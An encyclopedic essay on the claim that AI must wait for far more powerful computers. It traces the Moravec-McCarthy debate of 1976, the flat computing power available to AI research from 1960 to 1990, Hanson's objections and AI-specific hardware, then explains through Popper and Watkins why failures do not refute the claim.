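# The claim that AI must wait for far more powerful computers, and why it is hard to refute

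## What it means to say that AI must wait for faster computers

John McCarthy, who named the field, defined artificial intelligence (AI) as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines" in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). By the late 1950s many researchers were working on it, most of them by writing programs for ordinary computers. The programs fell far short of people, and researchers have disagreed ever since about why. Some thought computers were too slow and too small, and that AI would have to wait for better ones. Others thought computers were already fast enough, but that nobody knew how to program them to be intelligent.

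A *deferral argument* is the claim that AI doesn't exist yet because it must wait for future computers. Mark Humphrys, in *"Not Enough Stuff" Arguments in AI*, lists similar claims that AI needs more speed, bigger networks, more data, more time to learn (a child gets about twenty years) or a greater diversity of authors. These needs are hard to separate in practice, because a bigger network that learns from more data also needs a faster computer. Someone who asks for faster machines may mostly want them so that AI can learn from more data.

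### Necessity, sufficiency and the shortest route

The sentence "AI needs much faster computers" can mean at least three things.

- The *necessity claim* is that no program could do the task on present computers. This covers every possible program, including those nobody has thought of yet. Suppose each program that can do the task needs some amount of calculation. The necessity claim is that even the smallest of those amounts is more than a present computer can supply. Showing that today's programs are too slow does not establish it.
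- The *sufficiency claim* is that, given enough computing power, AI will follow with little further insight. This is mainly a claim about how much researchers already understand.
- The *shortest-route claim* is that AI may be possible on present machines, but the quickest way to it runs through faster ones.

A person can accept one of these and reject the others, as McCarthy did. Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford, estimated in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (May 1976) that computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems. McCarthy, who ran the laboratory where Moravec worked, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He rejected sufficiency because he saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also rejected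 necessity because he thought that present computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence. But he granted that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include the million-fold increase".

There is no contradiction here. One can believe that a crew could build a bridge by hand and still send for a crane.

Other people accept that AI needs faster computers but deny that faster computers would be enough. In 2007 McCarthy mentioned colleagues who thought AI required much faster computers "as well as new ideas", though he still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough.

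Even if a slower computer could do the job, a faster one would make AI quicker to develop, mostly because computing power can replace human labour. Moravec pointed out that a program in Lisp, a language convenient for AI research, needed 10 to 100 times the computing power of the same program hand-coded in the machine's own instructions, but was much easier to write. With enough computing power, a researcher can try the easier version first. Moravec also expected that researchers could then compare rival schemes by experiment, instead of having to find an efficient method before they could run anything.

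By 2007 chess programs played at grandmaster level, but McCarthy complained that they did so by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He expected that people who understood chess better would one day write equally strong programs that did far less calculation. If he was right, fast computers helped people build strong chess programs but were not necessary for it.

### Speed, memory and amounts of calculation

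*Compute* is the amount of calculation available or used. Older writers usually measured a computer's speed in *MIPS*, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The PDP-10, the machine in Moravec's comparison, carried out about one instruction per microsecond, or 1 MIPS. MIPS is a rough measure because an instruction may accomplish more on one machine than on another and, as the Lisp example shows, two programs can use very different numbers of instructions to do the same job.

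Modern AI developers measure the amount of computation in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the largest training runs for AI models have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. A PDP-10 that managed one floating-point operation per instruction would need about three trillion years to do that much arithmetic.

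Memory is a separate limit from speed. Moravec gave the example of a simple filter that subtracts from each point of a picture the average brightness around it. The PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to filter a picture of 256 by 256 points. A picture of a million points has about sixteen times as many, so it would take 160 seconds, "if storage constraints permitted it". But the machine's instructions could address only 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) memory locations, so the larger picture would not fit at one point per location. Too little memory can prevent a machine from producing an answer at all, rather than just delaying it, unless the programmer finds a way to process the data in pieces. For this reason Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated computers and animals on both power, in MIPS, and capacity, in megabytes.

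Training compute also differs from running compute, a distinction that hardly arose when people wrote AI programs by hand. Today developers *train* a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, by feeding it examples and adjusting the strengths of the connections. *Training compute* is the calculation done once to produce the model, and *running compute* is the calculation done each time somebody uses it. The two can differ enormously. Bengio and colleagues describe the main stage of training as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that a personal laptop can run a small finished model. Running compute has recently become more important because newer models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

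Anyone who proposes a *compute threshold*, an amount of computing power supposedly needed for some ability, therefore has to say whether it applies to training or running a model. Moravec was comparing running speeds when he gave his factor of a million. The necessity claim might also be true only of training, since an old computer might be able to run a model that it could never have trained in a human lifetime.

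### Better methods and spare machines

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that gives the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. Scher and Thiergart distinguish it from improvement in hardware, which they measure by how many operations a dollar buys. They give the example of a model that took 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the same training takes about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024.

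*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years physical compute grew ten-millionfold and algorithmic efficiency more than ten-thousandfold, so effective compute grew more than a hundred-billionfold. This calculation is a simplification, because some new methods are *scale-dependent innovations*, whose advantage grows with the compute they get. A researcher with a small machine cannot assume that these methods will give the same gain that a researcher with a huge machine has measured.

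If computers are already powerful enough for powerful AI and only the software is missing, there is a *hardware overhang*. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* adds the condition that, by the time somebody writes the software, enough hardware exists to run *many* powerful AI systems. Many more systems would then probably follow soon after the first. If the software is instead written while suitable hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

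Writers do not use the term "compute overhang" consistently. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses it for situations where new algorithms exploit existing computers far more efficiently than old ones did. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* separates overhangs before human-level AI from overhangs after it. The first group includes the case where developers find the right algorithm before they have scaled training up to the largest size they could soon afford. McCarthy's 1976 position implies an overhang in the simplest sense, that the computer was good enough and the program was missing. It does not imply that there were enough PDP-10s to run many such programs.

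### How long the wait would be

Suppose that computers fall short of some task by a factor of *G*, and that their speed doubles every *d* years. The wait is then

*d* × log₂ *G* years.

Closing a millionfold gap takes almost exactly 20 doublings, which multiply speed by 1,048,576. If speed doubles every two years, the wait is 40 years.

Now let better methods halve the compute that the task needs, also every two years. Each two-year period then closes the gap by a factor of four, and ten periods are enough, so the wait falls to 20 years. More generally, if the need halves every *h* years, the wait is

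log₂ *G* ÷ (1/*d* + 1/*h*) years.

Hardware and methods play the same part in this formula. If computers stopped improving but methods kept improving at the same rate, the wait would again be 40 years. Whether that could happen depends on the necessity claim. Better methods cannot reduce the computing power needed below what the best possible program requires. If that minimum exceeds the capacity of present machines, then at some point only better hardware will help.

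Developers with enough money can also use more computers instead of waiting for faster ones. Moravec thought in 1976 that engineers could close his millionfold gap in a decade, partly by connecting many processors together. Something like this has since happened in training. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, much faster than a doubling every two years.

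| What improves | Wait for a millionfold gap | Wait for a billionfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Speed doubles every two years | 40 years | 60 years |
| Speed doubles and the need halves every two years | 20 years | 30 years |
| Compute grows fivefold a year, with methods unchanged | about 9 years | about 13 years |

The length of the wait is not very sensitive to the size of the gap. If compute doubles every two years, underestimating the gap by a factor of ten makes the forecast date less than seven years too early. An error of four months in the doubling time shifts a 40-year forecast by about as much. These calculations give only the date at which enough compute arrives. Treating that date as the arrival of AI also requires the sufficiency claim.

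### What AI can do in late 2026, and what is left to wait for

AI systems running in existing data centres now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and finish software jobs that would take a skilled person days. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. For software, the research group METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains as how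 long people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide margin of error, and about five for its immediate predecessor. METR published new results in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). By then leading models had reached tasks of about a working week, according to a press report relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Models are weaker at judgment: when METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

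A deferral argument made today can therefore only concern what is still missing. For proving hard theorems, or for a day's programming, the wait is over. (That does not settle the dispute of 1976. Today's data centres *are* the faster computers that Moravec was asking for, so their success leaves open whether a PDP-10 could have done any of this.)

Anyone making the argument also has to name the task, because the same computer may be powerful enough for one task and not for another. McCarthy wrote that present computers could achieve human-level intelligence but only "perhaps" human-level vision. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allowed that the idea that existing hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous" for sensing, because eyes and ears process megabytes of raw data every second. At that rate, a 1-MIPS computer can spend at most about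 one instruction on each byte, however clever its programmer, whereas a logic puzzle that fits on a page sets no such obvious minimum for the computer's speed.

For the judgment tasks that models still fail, it is much less clear what the minimum computing power would be. Newsroom America points to a problem of method. Developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics by rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, but this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Someone could still reply that larger models will acquire judgment anyway. That would be a claim that greater size is sufficient for one particular ability, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does little to settle it.

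## What AI researchers said about computer power, 1950 to 2007

### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) tried to work out what a computer would need to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer could play this "imitation game" well enough that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person.

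Alan Turing thought the computers of 1950 had far too little memory to play the imitation game well. He guessed that the game needed about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (125 megabytes), some 6,000 times the roughly 165,000 digits held by the computer then running at Manchester. He expected engineers to supply the extra memory without much trouble. He thought machines probably didn't need to get any faster, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

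Turing called the problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (Sixty people at that rate, with no days off, write 1.1 billion digits, roughly the storage he thought the game required.) He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a much simpler program that could learn as a child does, and then teaching it.

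In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that existing computers might well be fast enough to imitate a brain, but would probably need at least a hundred times the Manchester machine's storage. He compared the programmer to someone on a desert island who wants to write a treatise on family life on Mars, but is short of paper and wouldn't know what to write anyway. Turing regarded the shortage of paper as a technical or financial problem, and not knowing what to write as the more fundamental one.

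Turing said that AI needed more memory but did not say that it needed faster machines, and he thought even the memory was a minor obstacle. He admitted in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) asked for money to hold the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College where AI got its name. They granted that the computers of the time might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they considered the major obstacle to be "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester, had worked on the design of IBM's 701, a large scientific computer, so the group included someone who knew what the machines could do. But the proposal contains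 no estimate of how much computing any of those higher functions would take. It also calls for a theory of the size of a calculation, which suggests that the four knew they had no good way to make such an estimate.

### The exchange of May 1976

McCarthy still held this view two decades later. He wrote in 1974 that AI research had not yet reached the point where faster computation alone would allow large advances, and he gave chess as an example. A program that follows every possible line of play to the end would not finish before the stars cool, even on absurdly fast hardware. But with a simple rule for ignoring irrelevant moves, a program can learn from a thousand positions what it would otherwise learn from a million. Someone who doesn't know the rule would need a computer a thousand times faster to get the same answer in the same time.

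In an essay of 12 May 1976, Hans Moravec argued that the millionfold shortfall in computing power was a "major distorting influence" on the field as well as a cause of delay. He said it made researchers spend their careers looking for economical methods "even where there is no evidence that they exist".

He compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown for millions of years that flight was possible, but people who tried to fly without a light and powerful enough engine found it "heartbreakingly difficult". "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and the builders of even a badly designed aeroplane could then learn aerodynamics from experience. He likewise expected inefficient AI programs on very fast computers to lead people to efficient ones sooner than theory would.

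The analogy holds only if AI researchers already had the equivalent of a badly designed aeroplane. Moravec asserted that they did. He wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", meaning programs that would work by sheer quantity of calculation if a computer could finish them. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, dated 29 May, McCarthy said he shared the general optimism but called this statement "simply false".

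McCarthy also proposed a test based on Moravec's figures. Anyone with a brute-force solution to vision should be able to demonstrate it over a weekend. One simple operation on a picture of a million points took a PDP-10 about 160 seconds, and Moravec supposed that human vision puts each image through about a thousand such operations. A full analysis of one picture should then take a PDP-10 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A KL-10, a newer model, would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

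Moravec's essay allows an even quicker test. He conceded that a computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, and so cut his estimate of the gap by a factor of 16. (McCarthy wanted a bigger cut.) With Moravec's cut, one picture takes 10,000 seconds on the older machine, or under three hours.

The test is hard to answer because it uses only Moravec's own figures, and because a program that needs two days for one picture is still a program. Moravec claims that brute-force solutions exist, but the passage doesn't name one for vision. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978), his revision of the essay two years later, repeats the claim word for word.

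People did run vision programs slowly in those years. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, says that in the late 1970s a program by David Marr and Ellen Hildreth took ten minutes to find the edges in one picture. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, recalls that by 1980 the Stanford Cart, a robot, could steer through an obstacle course using stereoscopic vision, but took five hours to cover 30 metres. Besides being slow, these programs produced only edges and a sparse map of obstacles, which is much less than human vision provides.

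But the test can show only whether a working method was already known. It doesn't address Moravec's other argument, that fast computers help people *find* methods. At 44 hours a picture, a researcher with a PDP-10 running day and night can complete about 200 trials a year, too few to get far in discovering a vision program by trial and error. This may be why McCarthy could reject the brute-force claim outright and still allow that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase in computer power.

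### Thirty years at one MIPS

Computers improved enormously after 1960 but AI did not, which is an obvious objection to Moravec's claim that the field lacked computing power. He answered that AI researchers never got the improvement. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. He called this *The big freeze* in a graph caption.

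| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Rough price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | that of a supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1,000,000 | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid to late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

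Until about 1990, AI researchers responded to falling computer prices by buying cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Moravec attributes this to a fall in funding after the early enthusiasm and a rise in the number of researchers who needed machines. By 1990 a computer that ran at 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) cost so little that there was no point in buying a cheaper one, so researchers began to buy faster ones. Individual AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those same years, programs that read text and recognised speech became reliable enough to sell, and robot vehicles drove across the United States with little human help.

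Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives an account much like Moravec's, but it covers only the second half of Moravec's thirty years, from about 1975 to the early 1990s. He says the gains in computing during that period went into replacing shared mainframes with a computer on every desk. The price of a scientist's computing fell by a factor of a thousand, but each scientist had about the same amount of it as before.

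Computer power also rose more during this period than Moravec's line shows. He put the PDP-10 at just under 1 MIPS and the KL-10, which the Stanford laboratory received as a gift in the late 1970s, at 1.5. McCarthy's figures of 160,000 and 32,000 seconds make the KL-10 five times as fast as the older machine. If both the 1.5 MIPS and the factor of five are right, the standard PDP-10 of the 1970s ran at only 0.3 MIPS. That error is small compared with a factor of 100,000, and the freeze in computer power still looks real.

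Brooks accepted the freeze but didn't think that computing power fully explained the slow progress. In 2001, after a decade of rapidly improving machines, he complained that models of living things still never worked as well as biology. He offered four possible reasons: a few wrong settings, models below some threshold of complexity, too little computing power, or something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined. He gave most of his space to the last.

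Chess is close to a comparison group, because chess programmers escaped the freeze. Computer companies liked the publicity and lent them their best machines. Moravec shows chess programs' ratings rising steadily from beginner's level in 1956 to world champion's level in 1997, and attributes the rise to "a handful of good ideas" and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of lines of play the machines could explore. Brooks thought MacHack, a 1965 program that examined a few thousand moves a second, already had the essential ideas. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million a second.

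That is good evidence that computing power held back computer chess. But chess is unusually well suited to search, and Brooks warned against generalising from it. He thought that even a computer with the processing power of a brain would not play Go well by brute-force search alone.

### Hanson's objections and the price of a researcher

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (March 1998), Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later known as an economist, asked Moravec whose computer was supposed to set the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, then a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the best computer that any AI researcher had, then Moravec needed to show that the best machine had become no more powerful between 1960 and 1990, which a graph of typical machines doesn't show.

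Moravec answered that nobody in AI had a supercomputer, outside a few exceptional areas. He said a minor reason was that "McCarthy and others didn't believe it was necessary" and had taught generations of students the same. The major reason was money, since even the few millions spent on AI over the decades, if pooled, would not have bought a serious supercomputer.

Moravec's own earlier figures make this a little hard to accept. In *Power and Presence* he described AI researchers of the mid-1960s using computers that cost $10 million. In his 1978 essay he put the largest scientific computers at about 100 times the speed of the standard PDP-10. They cost around $10 million, while a new PDP-10 cost half a million. Twenty laboratories could therefore have bought one large machine for the price of twenty PDP-10s, and an equal share would have given each of them five times as much computing.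 They would have had to schedule its use, though, and a robot that needs a computer immediately can't wait its turn. Still, lack of money alone doesn't explain why nobody tried, and the belief that the PDP-10 was good enough may have mattered more than Moravec allowed.

Moravec calculated that dismissing the researchers at 99% of AI sites and giving their equipment to the remaining 1% would have increased individual computer power a hundredfold, equivalent to about seven years of progress in hardware. He added that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, this would still have been worthwhile, because a tenth of the money for a hundredth of the researchers would leave each of them with ten times as much funding.

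Moravec did not, and he built a small model to explain why. In the model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year and a workstation another $100,000. The workstation delivers 100 MIPS in the first year, AI requires 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, the budget is $200 million a year, and a $100,000 workstation becomes powerful enough for AI in year 20. Moravec then considered what would happen if a funder supported fewer researchers and gave them bigger computers.

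His sums leave out the savings on salaries. If half the researchers go, the other half can take over their computers, which doubles the computing for each, and the freed salaries can buy still more. The last column of the table includes that money, with the total budget held at $200 million.

| Researchers kept | Computing for each, by Moravec's figures | Year the hardware suffices | With the saved salaries spent on computers too |
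|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 | year 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | 19 | 3 times as much, between years 18 and 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | 17 | 15 times as much, about year 16 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | 14 | 199 times as much, between years 12 and 13 |

By either calculation, firing 99% of the field would gain less than eight years. When computing costs halve every year, the falling price soon achieves more than a funder can by reallocating money. Moravec made the same point to another commentator, David Villa, who had asked why someone shouldn't simply spend the $20 million or more that a big enough computer would cost. Moravec preferred "hacking patiently towards AI" to a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner.

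Moravec also doubted that ten people could do the work. He thought AI would come from a great deal of trial and error, much of it down to luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a sensible reason to keep all the researchers, but it weakens his argument about the freeze. Between 1960 and 1990 the field did the reverse of what Hanson had suggested, adding many more researchers while keeping the computers at 1 MIPS. If more researchers mean more chances of success, the field's growth ought to have produced some progress. Moravec could say that researchers have no chance below some minimum of computing power, but then he'd need to say what the minimum is for each problem, and the graph of the freeze doesn't show that.

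Hanson remarked that the model was only a start. It gave the date when the hardware would be ready, but had no term for how many trials AI would take, what each would cost, or how the number of successful trials depends on both people and machines. He noted that without some penalty for hiring too many people at once, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody believes that is the best plan, so early work on slow machines must be worth something, and the argument is about how much.

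Hanson's second objection was to Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec had shown progress keeping pace with hardware in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought computer speed limited progress there. They chose problems they thought were limited by knowledge, where progress depended on how many facts people had put into the program. Moravec's examples therefore provide little evidence about those problems.

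Moravec replied that those researchers had made "a giant mistake" in thinking they could get full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He said that most of intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would help anyone to *acquire* the trillions of bytes. Moravec didn't fully answer, but he granted that bigger AI systems would require much more experiment and data gathering than anyone had attempted, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it. He also granted that if someone gave a few researchers an enormous computer overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He claimed only that computing power was "the pacing factor" under the conditions of 1998, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will follow once the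 power arrives.

### Computers built for AI

Some researchers neither waited for faster computers nor made do with the ones they had. They designed their own.

Lisp machines, which MIT researchers and then several companies built from the 1970s onwards, were single-user computers designed to run Lisp programs efficiently. They were meant to reduce the slowdown from writing in Lisp, which Moravec had estimated at a factor of 10 to 100. They made AI programmers more productive, so buying one fits best with the shortest-route claim. A buyer did not have to believe that AI was impossible on ordinary computers.

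Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, built computers for logical deduction and measured their speed in logical inferences per second. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence who took part in the 1998 commentary, cited the project against Moravec. He wrote that it had emphasized how many inferences its machines would perform, and that "not much came out of it". He considered speed one of several necessary conditions and thought the right structure mattered too. Moravec replied that the machines had been far too small for a fair trial. He argued that nobody expects a mouse to reason like a person, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a human's, and that computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million.

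W. Daniel Hillis, then a graduate student at MIT, proposed the most ambitious of these designs in *The Connection Machine* (1981). He started from semantic networks, which store knowledge as concepts linked by relations. An ordinary computer follows these links more or less one at a time, so searches take longer as the network grows. People don't seem to slow down in this way as they learn. Hillis wanted to give every concept and link its own simple processor, perhaps a million in all, so that processing power would grow with the network.

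Hillis defended the design by arguing, in effect, that ordinary computers could never be fast enough for AI. In *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics*, he calculated that a signal needs about a billionth of a second to cross a computer six inches wide from corner to corner. A machine that does one thing at a time could therefore become less than a hundred times faster than the best of its day, which he thought "not nearly fast enough to solve our million-scaled AI problems". He opened his doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine* (1985), with the hope of building a thinking machine, and said that it would have to process information faster than a conventional computer was ever likely to.

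Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, sold the computer, and a handful of AI laboratories received one. Moravec spent a sabbatical at the company in 1992 and tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot mapping program onto a model with 4,096 processors. The program repeatedly had to line up two separate grids, and messages between processors travelled so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation delivered 20, so two workstations would have done the same job for much less money and trouble. By his account, other AI users had the same experience. The machine was very good at calculations that fit naturally onto a grid, such as physical simulation. *The connection machine*, a 1984 abstract, had already said that a design meant for knowledge retrieval seemed to suit a much larger class of problems.

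Moravec thought that special hardware for AI generally failed because it took about five years to get such a machine and its software working well enough to use, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power for less. This fits his other estimates, that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of one specialised for the task and that computing power doubled every 18 months in the 1980s. At that rate, general-purpose computers would make up a tenfold disadvantage in log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which take about five years.

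The result of the calculation can change if the advantage is bigger or the team is quicker. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also joined the 1998 discussion, gave the example of Deep Blue, which used 256 special chess chips. Moravec estimated that a general computer would need 3 million MIPS to do the same work. Clemmensen guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could replace each chess chip. An ordinary desktop computer with less than $6,000 of extra parts might then match Deep Blue, and could be reprogrammed for other tasks. In that case, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI was already available and the rest was "'merely' a small matter of programming". He had started from Moravec's premise that AI needs enormous computing power, but reached a conclusion very close to McCarthy's.

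### McCarthy in 2007, and how far to trust the witnesses

McCarthy hadn't changed his mind. In 2007 he said that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, referring to the generation of machines he and Moravec had argued about. He wrote that "computer programs have plenty of speed and memory" but lack the intellectual mechanisms that their designers don't yet understand. He saw no advantage in parallel machines beyond their speed, and thought them awkward to program.

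He also said that if people do better than computers at a task, or if computers need a lot of calculation to do as well as people, then the programmers don't understand the task. By this rule, both Deep Blue's victory and what he called the "scandalous weakness" of Go programs were signs of ignorance. The rule may be good advice to a scientist who wants to understand thinking, but it is useless for finding out whether AI needs faster computers, because it leads to the same conclusion whether a program fails or succeeds through heavy calculation.

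Moravec offered a less flattering explanation of why so many people agreed with McCarthy. In the 1978 essay he wrote that early researchers had commonly suspected their machines were much too small, but that the field had since swept the idea "under the rug", partly, he thought, for fear that funders would consider AI impractical. The Dartmouth proposal partly supports his account of the early researchers, since it raises the possibility but ranks it second. He gives no evidence for the motive, and it doesn't fit McCarthy well, since McCarthy made the same case in private notes on a young colleague's paper, where he had no funder to persuade.

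In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled McCarthy as holding that existing computers were sufficient and that AI lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The 1976 notes support this account, but Moravec omits the concession about the shortest path. With that concession, the two men agreed much more about what to do next than about what was possible.

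AI researchers' views on computer power depended heavily on their field. Moravec recalled the common opinion in AI laboratories that, with the right program, readily available computers could match any human skill. This seemed obvious in the 1950s, when one computer did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, and defensible in the 1970s, when programs reasoned and played games at a modest human level. Researchers in vision and robotics disagreed, because a single image filled their computer's memory and a serious analysis of it took hours.

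Both groups reported their own experience accurately. A researcher who has waited hours for a picture knows that a particular program is too slow on a particular machine, and their testimony is good evidence of that. But the claim that AI must wait for far more powerful computers is about every program anyone could write. McCarthy's denial of it was about a program nobody had written, so neither he nor Moravec had experience to draw on for this question.

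## Why failure does not refute the claim

Suppose a team tries to build an intelligent program on the best computer of its day and fails. The team can conclude that its ideas were wrong or that the computer was not powerful enough. The failure itself does not favour either conclusion. Years later, another team can fail on a computer a thousand times as fast and face the same choice.

In its simplest form, the sufficiency claim is that AI succeeds at some amount of computing power, *C*. A failure on a computer of power *P* suggests at most that *C* is greater than *P*. Because the claim sets no upper limit on *C*, no number of failures contradicts it.

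Strictly, a failure shows only that the people who had the computer didn't find a program that worked. Such a program may have existed, so the failure doesn't even show that *C* is greater than *P*.

### Mermaids, solvents and haunted houses

The philosopher Karl Popper used the term *strictly existential* for statements that something exists, with no limit of place or time. He held that they are not part of empirical science, because no observation could refute them. Watkins's 1957 paper *Between Analytic and Empirical*, which defends Popper, gives two examples. "There does not exist a metal that fails to expand when heated" applies everywhere in the universe, so anyone can test it by heating a piece of metal. "There exists a metal that fails to expand when heated" does not specify where the metal is, so even a century of heating metals could not refute it.

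Such a statement can lose its content gradually. If a mermaid lives in a stretch of water that a searcher can explore completely, the probability that the searcher will see her is 1. If the searcher can explore only a random tenth of the water, the probability is 0.1. If there is no boundary, Watkins puts the probability at zero, so a searcher who finds no mermaid has learned nothing.

The claim that AI will succeed with some amount of computing power does not predict success on any particular computer, so failure on one does not refute it. A claim that AI will succeed somewhere below 10³⁰ operations is testable, because it predicts success for anyone who can run that many.

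People who say AI must wait for faster computers often mean, more broadly, that for every task a person can do, some amount of computing power would let a machine do it. Watkins calls statements of the form "for all … there exists some …" *all-and-some* statements. His main example, taken from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is that every substance is soluble in some solvent. If a substance has not dissolved in any liquid tried so far, another liquid may still dissolve it, so these failures don't refute the statement. Nobody can prove the statement either, since there is always another substance to try.

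People can collect examples in favour of the claim. Watkins compares this with the belief that a house is haunted. Someone who sits up all night and hears rustling has support for the belief, but a quiet night does not refute it, because a believer can say that ghosts are often invisible. People can easily treat computing power the same way, counting each success on a larger machine as support for the claim and each failure as a reason to buy an even larger one.

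Such statements still have content, because they contradict other statements. "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts "gold is insoluble", and "enough computing power will do any task" contradicts "no computer will ever do this one". Some are also testable. "Everybody has a mother" has the same form as "everybody has a soul-mate", but we know how to look for a person's mother because an umbilical cord once joined them. The claim about computing power would be testable too if a theory specified how to find the amount needed for a given task.

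Hempel (1958) replied that Watkins's arguments did not soundly support his contention. They disagreed about whether such statements deserve to be called empirical, but they agreed that no observation report is incompatible with the solvent hypothesis, and Watkins quotes Hempel as writing this. Hempel still thought that observations could count against the hypothesis. He is right about a claim that a threshold lies somewhere in a limited range, and it is possible to calculate how much observations count against such a claim.

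### Five ways to keep the claim after a failure

The easiest way is never to state a threshold. Fortune (2025) recalls the motto "scale is all you need", which people printed on T-shirts, and a remark from May 2022 by Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The remark contains no amount of compute and no date, so no particular model could have proved him wrong. (He went on to mention making models safer and more efficient, so he didn't think that size was all that remained.)

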